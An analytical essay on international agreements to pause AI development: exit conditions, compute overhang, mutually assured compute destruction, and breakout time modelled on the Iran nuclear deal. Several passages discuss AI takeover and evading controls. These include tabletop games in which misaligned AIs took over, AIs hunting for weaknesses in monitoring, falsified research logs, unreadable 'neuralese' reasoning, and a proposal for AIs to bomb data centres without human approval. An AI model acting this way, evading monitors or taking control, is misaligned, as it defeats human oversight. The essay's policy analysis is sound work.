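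The remaining option is to restrict AI now and decide later what conditions would end the restrictions. Finke adapts this from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI is developing too fast to postpone the limits, so Finke would set them first and the conditions for relaxing them later.

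### Five years, and then what?

Finke recommends a combination of these. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

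This approach has advantages. Governments are more willing to sign a short treaty, and the experts would have five years of experience under the restrictions before they had to define safety. Requiring the parties to accept the conditions also guards against an organisation that is too strict or too lax.

The plan is weakest if the parties never agree. Suppose China accepts the proposed conditions but the United States thinks they are too strict. An extension also needs agreement, so the United States could refuse that too, and the restrictions would end regardless of the danger. The party that most wants to be free of the agreement can therefore end the restrictions on its own. Even if both sides accepted the extension, they could deadlock again two years later, and Finke provides no further step.

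More signatories would make deadlock more likely. Finke's 33 signatories are China and the 32 members of NATO. If each would independently accept a given set of conditions with probability 0.98, all 33 would accept it only about half the time. Finke suggests that the approval of a chosen subset could be enough. That would stop a small state from blocking everyone, but the subset would surely include both the United States and China.

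Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap over those five years. If algorithms improved threefold each year and the members didn't lower the cap, by the end it would permit a model that would have needed about 240 times as much compute at the start.

### Why the default matters

An agreement's text determines what happens when its members disagree about ending it, and an example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two parties hold three reviews. At each review, each party favours continuing with probability 0.7, independently of the other party and of its own earlier opinions.

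If both parties must renew the agreement to keep it in force, the probability that it survives one review is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The probability that it survives all three is 0.49³, or about 0.12.

If the agreement continues unless both parties vote to lift it, it ends at a given review with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It therefore lasts through one review with probability 0.91, and through all three with probability 0.91³, or about 0.75. This makes it more than six times as likely to last as before, although the parties' support for it has not changed.

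Finke's plan is close to the lapsing rule, while MIRI's agreement is close to the continuing rule. MIRI's agreement has unlimited duration, and its council can change the main text only by consensus. Scher and colleagues say this protects the agreement against short-term pressure to weaken it.

Free withdrawal removes most of that protection. A party that wants to lift the restrictions but cannot persuade the other could leave. A two-party agreement then survives only when both want it, so its chance of passing three reviews falls back to 0.12. But some governments that would vote to lift the restrictions would hesitate to be the only one to leave. If a party in that position left half the time, the agreement would survive with probability 0.34, and if it left a quarter of the time, 0.52. MIRI's demand that a departing state give up its chips can be understood as an attempt to keep the probability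 of survival high.

The example assumes that the parties form their opinions independently. If they always agreed, the chance of survival would be 0.7³, or 0.34, under either rule. The default therefore matters most when Washington and Beijing interpret the same evidence differently, which is also when they would find it hardest to agree on a condition for relaxing the restrictions.

### The argument over exit plans

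Critics of MIRI's agreement, including supporters of Plan A's approach, complain that it has no exit plan. Scher and colleagues do list some possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, and experts would agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project would develop AI with due caution. Leaders could add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. But the draft agreement makes none of these a binding test. It provides for a review conference every three years and leaves the decision to the council.

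MIRI's defenders reply that the decision should be left to the council. Once researchers can make a credible case that a particular system is safe, the council can examine that case with far more knowledge than anyone has now. They argue that a detailed test written today would be guesswork, and Finke's difficulty in finding a good test supports them on this point.

The critics have a better argument that the conditions for ending the restrictions might never be met. Under MIRI's limits on training and research, alignment researchers would have to build their track record on relatively weak systems and might learn little about strong ones. Defenders think a team that needed more computing power could apply to the council for it. The critics answer that a council that approved such requests would be running something much like Plan A.

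Plan A more clearly sets out when to pause and what would justify continuing. Astral Codex Ten would require more confidence to build superintelligence than to hand some government powers to expert-level AIs. If those AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, it would wait until then. This would rely heavily on the judgment of systems whose trustworthiness is in question, so there would have to be very good evidence for trusting them before giving them any government powers.

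Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disagreements between the two governments. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a procedure for settling trade disputes. The critic also suspects that a procedure for Plan A would be hard to find, because one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

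One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author also thought that even without one, a deal that let governments see each other's research and handle disputes case by case would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but it would do little to reassure a government that has to sign first. MIRI's plan names who would decide when to end the restrictions but gives them no test to apply, while Plan A describes the path in detail but leaves open who would decide.

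Waiting for certainty also has risks. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find might reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster, after something over a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually put dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". Plan A also holds, according to quotations in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, that the best plans for a complete shutdown admit that it will end. Such a plan would stop development, give the world several years to think, and then resume development.

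Scher and colleagues are willing to wait much longer, but they see the same problem. They write that leaders may one day have to compare the risk of keeping the agreement while a secret project builds superintelligence with the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Members could then lift the restrictions while AI was still dangerous because they no longer trusted the restrictions to hold, and none of Finke's conditions is designed for that case.

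### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public proposal of conditions for ending a ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the step. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from leading AI scientists to the Duke of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

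By Finke's criteria, scientific consensus is a version of the preparedness condition, with the same strengths and the same difficulty of measurement. Someone would have to decide which scientists count and how much dissent is too much. Public support is easier to measure, at least in countries with free polling, but it is a poor guide to safety. People could welcome a dangerous system that promised to cure cancer, or reject a safe one that threatened their jobs. The argument for including public support is that everyone would have to live with the result, so they should consent to it. The sentence makes both conditions necessary for ending the ban but leaves open whether meeting them is enough.

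In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense.

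In an exchange quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He said he would not have protested a statement against ever building superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed the drafters added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

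Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison is a fair defence of a public statement, which can leave definitions for later. But treaty drafters would have to answer Ball's question, because researchers would need to know what they could still do during the ban.

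### When a temporary ban stays

If nobody can show that the conditions hold, a ban meant to be temporary could become permanent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) explains why that might be a grave loss. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive will die of age and disease without radical advances in medicine, so in Bostrom's models even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The models take a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by what is good for existing people. Anyone who also gives great weight to the generations that extinction would prevent has a much stronger reason to wait.

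Requiring both parties to agree before restrictions are lifted protects a useful agreement, but it can also keep the restrictions in place after the danger has passed. Suppose the danger has passed and each of two parties independently favours lifting the restrictions with probability 0.7 at each review. The restrictions then have a 51% chance of surviving one review and a 13% chance of surviving three. With reviews every three years, as in MIRI's draft, the ban has about an even chance of lasting at least three years too long. If the restrictions instead lapsed unless both parties agreed to renew them, the chance of surviving even one review would be 9%. Whether it is worse to end the restrictions too late or too early depends on how bad an early end would be, and people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will accept many years of unnecessary restrictions to avoid ending them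 too early.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides moratoriums on technology into those that were soon lifted and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans. The short ones include the voluntary halt to some genetic engineering in 1974 and the American pause, begun in 2014, on funding for research that makes certain viruses more dangerous. Many countries banned human cloning around the turn of the century and have kept those bans.

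The two short moratoriums ended after scientists or officials had written safety rules to replace them. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that let most genetic engineering resume, and in 2017 the American government lifted its funding pause when it adopted a new review process. Both cases support Finke's idea of giving an organisation the job of writing the next set of rules from the start. But writing rules for AI would be much harder. The biologists could begin with small experiments in sealed laboratories and learn from their mistakes, whereas a serious mistake with superintelligence might kill the people writing the rules.

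## What happens to AI development if the agreement breaks down

Suppose the United States and China agree at the start of 2030 to pause AI development for three years, and the pause expires on schedule. Legally, the pause was fully reversible, since both countries are free to resume development. But its material reversibility is very low, because chip factories kept running during the pause and both countries now have far more computing power than when they signed. The race that follows could therefore be much more dangerous than the one they stopped.

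If a pause agreement collapses, AI development will be back where it started only if the world's chips and its knowledge of how to use them have stayed the same. This condition applies to Astral Codex Ten's prediction that if the parties do nothing for fifty years, the agreement will probably collapse and "we're right back where we started".

### Why the next race would be faster

Compute overhang is compute that accumulates during a pause and would speed up AI progress if the pause ended. The early web benefited from something similar. It quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because people already had the computers and modems it needed (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026).

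Plan A would create a very large overhang. From about 2030, it would hold back software improvements but let companies keep building data centres, partly because the extra compute is useful for safety research. The best-known calculation of the consequences is in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan.

In Plan A's scenario, the world's compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, or about fivefold each year. Over three years, that adds up to 2.1 orders of magnitude, roughly a hundredfold increase. Forethought then allows one more year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2, which adds another 1.9. By 2040 the world would have about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

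The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, after two such increases, the explosion would therefore run about 5² = 25 times as fast as in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, after four, the explosion would run about 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, which Forethought rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

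Both the growth rates and the factor of five are judgments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier publication from the same group, projects that compute will grow 2.25-fold a year up to the end of 2027. Plan A's fivefold growth is much faster, presumably because AIs and robots would by then be helping to build the factories. If compute kept growing 2.25-fold a year, it would rise about elevenfold in three years, and a collapse in 2033 would make the explosion five or six times as fast, rather than 25 times.

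The factor of five is even harder to check, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The result is very sensitive to this factor, as the table shows for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | Length after a collapse in 2033 | Length after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (AI Futures Project's estimate) | 15 days | 14 hours |
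| Threefold | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| Twofold | 3 months | 23 days |

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some of the delays in AI progress can't be shortened by adding compute. For example, more chips won't speed up an experiment that needs a week to give a result. To fit a year's progress into a day, AIs would have to find ways around almost every such delay immediately, before testing whether they worked. This makes the 14-hour figure hard to take literally, but it is a weaker objection to the two-week figure. Kokotajlo's own illustration to 80,000 Hours was not far from two weeks. He said a project one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be one month from it in 2033.

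How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous the race was to begin with. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether without the pause, has far more to lose, because the pause could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

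Banned algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, a consortium of governments decides which published methods are too dangerous to use. Because these methods would already be public, a state that left the agreement could adopt all of them almost at once. Forethought's figures of 25 and 600 don't include this effect, so they may be too low in that respect.

During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and know-how to start an intelligence explosion, which would make the pause less stable. A government that suspected a rival of secretly preparing one would be tempted to start its own first, because the winner might have superintelligence within a week.

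Kokotajlo's team has simulated roughly this kind of collapse in about ten tabletop games in which the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. These games went much better on average than those without a deal. But in about two of them, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, the players limited the compute available for AI development without monitoring the research, and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, development advanced rapidly, and misaligned AIs took over. So few games are weak evidence, but they illustrate how an ordinary change of government could end a pause at a bad moment.

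### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A proposes a remedy for the overhang, called mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each side can disable or destroy the data centres the other has built since signing.

Kokotajlo recommends two methods that would let the United States and China each cut off the other's AI chips if the agreement collapsed. In the first, American chips would work only as long as they kept receiving encrypted permission from China, and Chinese chips would need permission from the United States. In the second, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its new ones in Canada. Each country could then seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips rather than let the other country have them. He considers this much safer than Chinese missiles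 hitting data centres in Northern Virginia, which could start a world war. He recommends using both methods because some people distrust a technical switch that could be hacked, and others cannot imagine America building its data centres in Mongolia.

Countries would have to agree to host the data centres. One sceptic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* does not believe Canadian voters would let China build thousands of them, especially if China chose Canada as a soft target for the United States. Kokotajlo would look for another host. He thinks several countries would want the money, and the influence they would gain from hosting the world's most important machines.

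Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", safe from its rival. The reserves would match the balance before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, so a breakdown would return the parties to where they started, at least in hardware. If the reserves also matched the amount of compute in 2030, they would make up only about a ten-thousandth of the world's compute by 2040.

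The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, also quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likes that a few actors could each trigger a worldwide shutdown. He prefers this to a system that would let powerful countries switch off their opponents' chips and exempt themselves.

Forethought doubts that the remedy would work. The other side would have to notice a violation very quickly. If detection took several days, the explosion might already be over. Even if it were only half finished, the cheating country could copy its model weights and new algorithms to a safe place before it lost its data centres, then start rebuilding with a lead. A well-prepared country would sabotage the monitoring first and copy out its results as it went. It could also put millions of expert-level AIs to work looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Forethought suggests training AIs everywhere to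 refuse such work, but admits that people trying to strengthen the system would need AIs to do much the same work.

Kokotajlo proposes total research transparency, in which companies would publish their research logs in real time so that rival firms and foreign governments could raise the alarm immediately. Monthly inspections would give a cheat a month to work in. Real-time logs would be a big improvement if they were genuine, but a government planning to cheat would try to falsify them first.

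The victim would also have to destroy the compute quickly. A cheating country might secretly disable the switches in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought proposes a partial solution, which is to keep each country's armed forces well away from the country that hosts its chips. But the arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop an intelligence explosion in Europe, and China might join Europe instead. Kokotajlo concedes that arguments over who may destroy what could prevent countries from reaching a good deal at all.

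Forethought worries most about whether a government would be willing to destroy the other side's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from launching its missiles, which is the act that everyone wants to prevent. Under Plan A, the act to prevent is a secret intelligence explosion, and destroying the data centres is the punishment for it, so fear of retaliation would discourage the punishment. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own.

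China would have other reasons to hesitate. The United States would already be ahead and could have saved its most important discoveries, so destroying the data centres would not win the race for China. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, because surviving factories would soon replace the lost chips and surviving robots would soon replace the lost factories. Plan A would put all of these in special zones that the rival could destroy, and by the late 2030s those zones would contain most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that NVIDIA successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying most of the economy to be orders of magnitude greater.

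Kokotajlo replied to 80,000 Hours that the cost of destruction is meant to be enormous, because countries would threaten it over tariffs if it were cheap. He wants governments to use it only against something they fear even more, and to handle smaller disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that this might fail. A new pro-AI president might point to real progress in alignment and let American companies start an intelligence explosion. Other governments might be only half convinced that it was safe, but unwilling to wreck their economies over something they thought would probably turn out fine. Kokotajlo still thinks this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

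The threat to destroy data centres depends on governments being frightened at the right time. As the economy came to rely more on AI, destroying the data centres would become more expensive every year, so governments would have to be more frightened before they acted. Meanwhile, the growing stock of chips would make an intelligence explosion faster and more dangerous. The threat would therefore probably become less believable as the need for it grew.

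As one solution, Forethought suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. Neither government seems likely to agree to this. A false alarm could destroy most of both economies, and the reason for the pause is that nobody yet knows how to make AI trustworthy enough.

People might not recognise a violation either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile launch, whereas a warning about AI would come from experts who often disagree. It also predicts that both governments would worry about a shutdown being triggered for other reasons. China might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and that it would come out ahead if both sides lost theirs. An unstable American president might trigger a shutdown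 on a whim. Buterin likes that a few leaders could each trigger the shutdown, but this also means that one reckless leader would be enough to cause it.

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind predicts that Plan A's incentives would push the race into a more dangerous contest between states. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project team answers that the race would be more manageable than by default, because countries would have mechanisms for slowing down together. That seems right for a deal under strain, but those mechanisms would be unlikely to survive a war over Taiwan, which is on Kokotajlo's own list of ways the deal could end.

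### The time and cost of rebuilding

Specialists in nuclear disarmament have long worried that states might disarm and later rearm. In 2000 the members of the NPT agreed that a "principle of irreversibility" should apply to disarmament. No state can make its disarmament completely irreversible, because a country that has built a bomb can build another. Researchers therefore treat irreversibility as a matter of degree and measure it by the time and money a state would need to rebuild its weapons.

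By this measure, taking a warhead off its missile and putting it in storage does little, since the owner can put it back. Russia went much further between 1993 and 2013, when it diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations. To use that uranium in weapons, somebody would have to enrich it again. South Africa is in between. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990 but kept the uranium, so it could rearm sooner than a country starting from nothing.

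Advocates of nuclear disarmament and Plan A have much the same aim, which is that a state that returns to the race should have a long way to go. The vocabulary is confusing because the advocates want disarmament to be irreversible, while Plan A calls for a reversible build-up of chips. The nuclear measure is useful for judging how well Plan A's safeguards would achieve the shared aim.

A chip that has stopped working because China withheld its permission is undamaged, much like a warhead in storage. If its American owner found a way around the lock, the chip could start again at once. If a chip is destroyed, a factory has to make a new one. If the factory is gone too, rebuilding it takes years with today's methods, though perhaps much less time with the robots that Plan A expects. Anyone who has kept a copy of an algorithm can use it again immediately.

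Knowledge of how to train frontier models seems less likely to fade than knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world might partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because designing them depends on skills that are never fully written down and that disappear when nobody practises them. Training frontier models must also involve some skills of this kind. But much more of the knowledge is in code, which a computer can run exactly as before, and Plan A would publish nearly all of it.

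### Freezing chips or freezing algorithms

Forethought proposes the reverse of Plan A. States would ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, developers could start building data centres again, but construction would take time, whereas under Plan A the data centres would already exist.

Adding compute has advantages as a way to make AI more capable. At present, many models reason in a "chain of thought", written in ordinary words that people can read. A more efficient design might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". With plenty of compute, developers can keep the readable version even though it is less efficient. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safety method that needs ten times as much compute. If the supply grows tenfold in a year or two, developers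 will soon have enough to use the method, but if the supply is frozen, using it will slow their work tenfold.

He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones, because the techniques that kept the old design under control can fail on a new one. A new design also can't be uninvented. Kokotajlo nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that Forethought's version was very reasonable and that he would be very happy with it.

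Forethought accepts that growth through compute is probably safer while a deal lasts. But it argues that researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, and that they could do so with help from weaker AIs whose reasoning is still readable. Software is also more likely than chips to leak to secret projects. Forethought would reduce this risk with better security and by favouring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, or only on the particular chips that legitimate projects use.

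Its main argument for freezing chips first is that this keeps more options open. Nobody yet knows whether governments could detect cheating and destroy data centres fast enough, or whether they could eliminate secret projects. If states freeze chips and later find they can't align the new software, they can lift the freeze and build more data centres. If they build the data centres first and then find they can't reliably destroy them, they have to demolish some of the world's most valuable property in peacetime, which hardly anyone would want to do.

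This is a strong argument, but it overlooks the algorithms that researchers would discover during a chip freeze. States could add chips later, but they could not remove those algorithms. If one of them made superintelligence possible on existing chips, the freeze would not help much. The alternative leaves more chips in place, which governments could destroy but probably wouldn't. On balance, the chip freeze still looks better for anyone who expects the deal to collapse, because it does not rely on a government carrying out a ruinous threat. Someone who expects the deal to last has more reason to want the extra compute.

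There is also a case for restricting chips even if an intelligence explosion is not close. Another commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thinks current language models learn new skills too slowly to set one off, but that their revenue pays for a huge build-up of chips, which any researcher who found a better method could then use. On this view, the stock of chips is the main danger, regardless of who finds that method or when.

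MIRI's plan would hold back both better algorithms and better chips, so if the agreement collapsed, the parties would be much closer to where they began than under either of the other plans. Compute would still accumulate if members kept making today's chips to run existing models. To prevent that, they would have to limit the number of chips as well as their quality.

Kokotajlo objects that a secret project could eventually overtake countries that had stopped completely. Under Plan A, the open projects can adjust their speed to stay ahead of it, though they would still have to go slowly because a secret project would copy much of their work. His other argument, that a shutdown wouldn't last, is weaker than it appears, because a shutdown that collapsed would leave a much smaller overhang than Plan A and so do less harm, unless governments really would destroy Plan A's data centres.

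### Who gains from a collapse

An agreement can also change which country would win the race that follows it. In Plan A's scenario, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. The United States would go from having ten times China's compute to less than twice as much. China would also know the best algorithms, since everyone would have published them.

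If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a much better position than if there had never been a deal. If both sides destroyed the new data centres, they would fall back on their reserves and the United States would regain its tenfold lead, but China would keep the algorithms and probably most of what it had learned about making chips. Forethought thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant, and fears that this would end in a single global dictatorship. It doesn't consider this a decisive objection to Plan A, because it thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

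These shares also make the threat of destruction more believable from the United States than from China. China would lose most of its relative position by carrying out the threat, whereas the United States would regain its old lead. The mechanism would therefore probably do more to deter China from cheating than to deter the United States. An American president who regretted how far China had caught up might even be tempted to carry out the threat. China would have good reason to consider this before signing.

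Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that these same terms would make the plan unacceptable in the United States. Kokotajlo replies that the United States stays ahead in compute throughout the scenario. This is true, but a lead of 35 to 20, down from 80 to 8, may not satisfy senators. Forethought would like to see versions of the plan that do more to preserve the existing balance. However, China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Freezing data centre construction would preserve more of the American lead in hardware, but might make China less willing to sign.

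## How much time states have to answer a violation

Sanctions, or the threat to destroy a rival's data centres, can stop a violation only if somebody notices it and acts before it succeeds. A breakout occurs when a party secretly or openly resumes forbidden development to gain a decisive lead. The response window is the time after a breakout begins during which the other parties can still respond effectively. Much of this thinking comes from nuclear arms control, where the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed for a window of one year.

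### The Iran deal's one-year target

For nuclear weapons, breakout time usually means the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Fuel for power stations typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons need about 90%. Iran raises the percentage by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Its breakout time therefore depends on how many centrifuges it has, how good they are, and how much enriched uranium it starts with.

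Iran's deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany restricted all three, on terms listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. For ten years Iran could run only 5,060 centrifuges, all of a basic type, and it had to dismantle more than 13,000 others. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Under these limits, Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Jon Wolfsthal, an Obama administration official, later wrote that the year was meant to leave time for an international response.

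The one-year figure applied only if Iran used the plants it had declared, although the American government long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret one. The figure also left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had been useful for structuring the negotiations and for "selling" the deal politically.

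The deal also made UN sanctions unusually easy to restore, through a mechanism diplomats called "snapback". Normally, Russia or China can veto any attempt by the Security Council to punish Iran. Under the deal, a participant that complained of serious non-compliance could force the council to vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto continuing it, and the sanctions would then return.

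The negotiators had prepared for Iran to violate the deal, but the United States withdrew first, in May 2018. From July 2019, international inspectors found that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. By March 2022, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. They also said that a return to the deal would no longer restore the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. The deal had low material reversibility, since nobody could take that knowledge back.

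Snapback took much longer. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, but the other participants argued that a country that had left the deal had no right to, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany invoked it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the snapback provision was due to expire, and the sanctions returned on 27 September (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2025). By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

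The June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear plants gained perhaps half a year. American intelligence estimated that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months before the strikes and nine to twelve months after them, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The strikes also ended inspections at the bombed plants. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran still had not let inspectors back in or explained what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. A second American and Israeli offensive began in February 2026, during negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* In June, Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end that war. The UN's nuclear chief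 warned that a promise from Iran would not be enough without inspections, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

### Detection, decision and action

Three steps must fit inside the response window: someone has to detect the violation, governments have to decide that it matters and what to do, and then they have to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes a similar division from a 1989 American assessment of START, which distinguished collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

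Inspectors detected Iran's violations much faster than governments responded to them. The first breaches of the deal's limits were verified in July 2019, and UN sanctions returned more than six years later. The procedure accounted for little of that delay, since the deal allowed 35 days for settling a dispute and another 30 for snapback. Governments that wanted to act could have finished those 65 days well within a one-year breakout time. The same procedure would have been far too slow once breakout time had fallen to a week.

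Governments have been slow since then too. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 but did not report this to the Security Council until 9 September 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China will probably veto any serious response.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge the same problem in their draft AI agreement. It leaves the world's AI chips in existence, so a country that defied it might build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If members scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and determined governments to compensate for the shorter time to respond. The Iran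 case gives some support for relying on verification, at least while inspectors have access, but much less for relying on governments to act with determination.

Unlike half-enriched uranium, which can't help anyone run a centrifuge, a half-finished AI project may already have a model that speeds up the rest of the research. This also shortens the time states have to respond.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead for a while

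Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a formal model of how long the response window for an AI pause would be and how it would change. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, which Gan calls diffusion.

The two sources of progress behave differently when the leader stops. The follower's own research, at speed a, closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Copying closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower draws level after

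T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a.

Here u is the ratio of copying to original research at the moment the leader stops. When u is large, the follower has mostly been copying the leader's discoveries. It closes much of the gap quickly, but then runs out of things to copy and has to close the rest through its own slow research.

For a six-month lead to last twelve months, u must be about 3.9, meaning copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress. The corresponding δ is about 0.132, so the formula gives ln(4.9) / 0.132, or 12 months. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

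The twelve months are an input to this calculation. Gan takes both the lead and the catch-up time from Plan A's forecasters, then calculates how much copying those figures imply. The forecasters estimate a lead of four to eight months. A four-month lead implies a copying share of 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. Nobody has measured the real share. If Chinese companies depend less on American discoveries than the model assumes, the United States would lose its lead sooner during a pause.

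### Why the window shrinks

Suppose both countries pause all research on making AI more capable. The gap between them stays the same, but data centres keep growing, so a country that cheats in the second year has more computing power to cheat with than it would have had in the first. This growth weakens the agreement well before any collapse, and it would also make the race after a collapse faster.

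In Gan's full simulation, compute doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold in a year. This only doubles the speed of research, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that broke out on the first day would need 12 months to pass the frozen leader. If it waited a year, it would need 8.61 months, and if it waited two years, 5.74 months. The time falls by less than half each year because the extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its copying.

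An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow later, even if it still detects violations just as quickly. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breakout, they would discover one that began on the first day of the pause in time. If the breakout began a year later, the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month when the inspectors raised the alarm.

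### How much monitoring the parties will pay for

Gan then asks whether both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each can pause or advance, and the example assigns a value to every outcome:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

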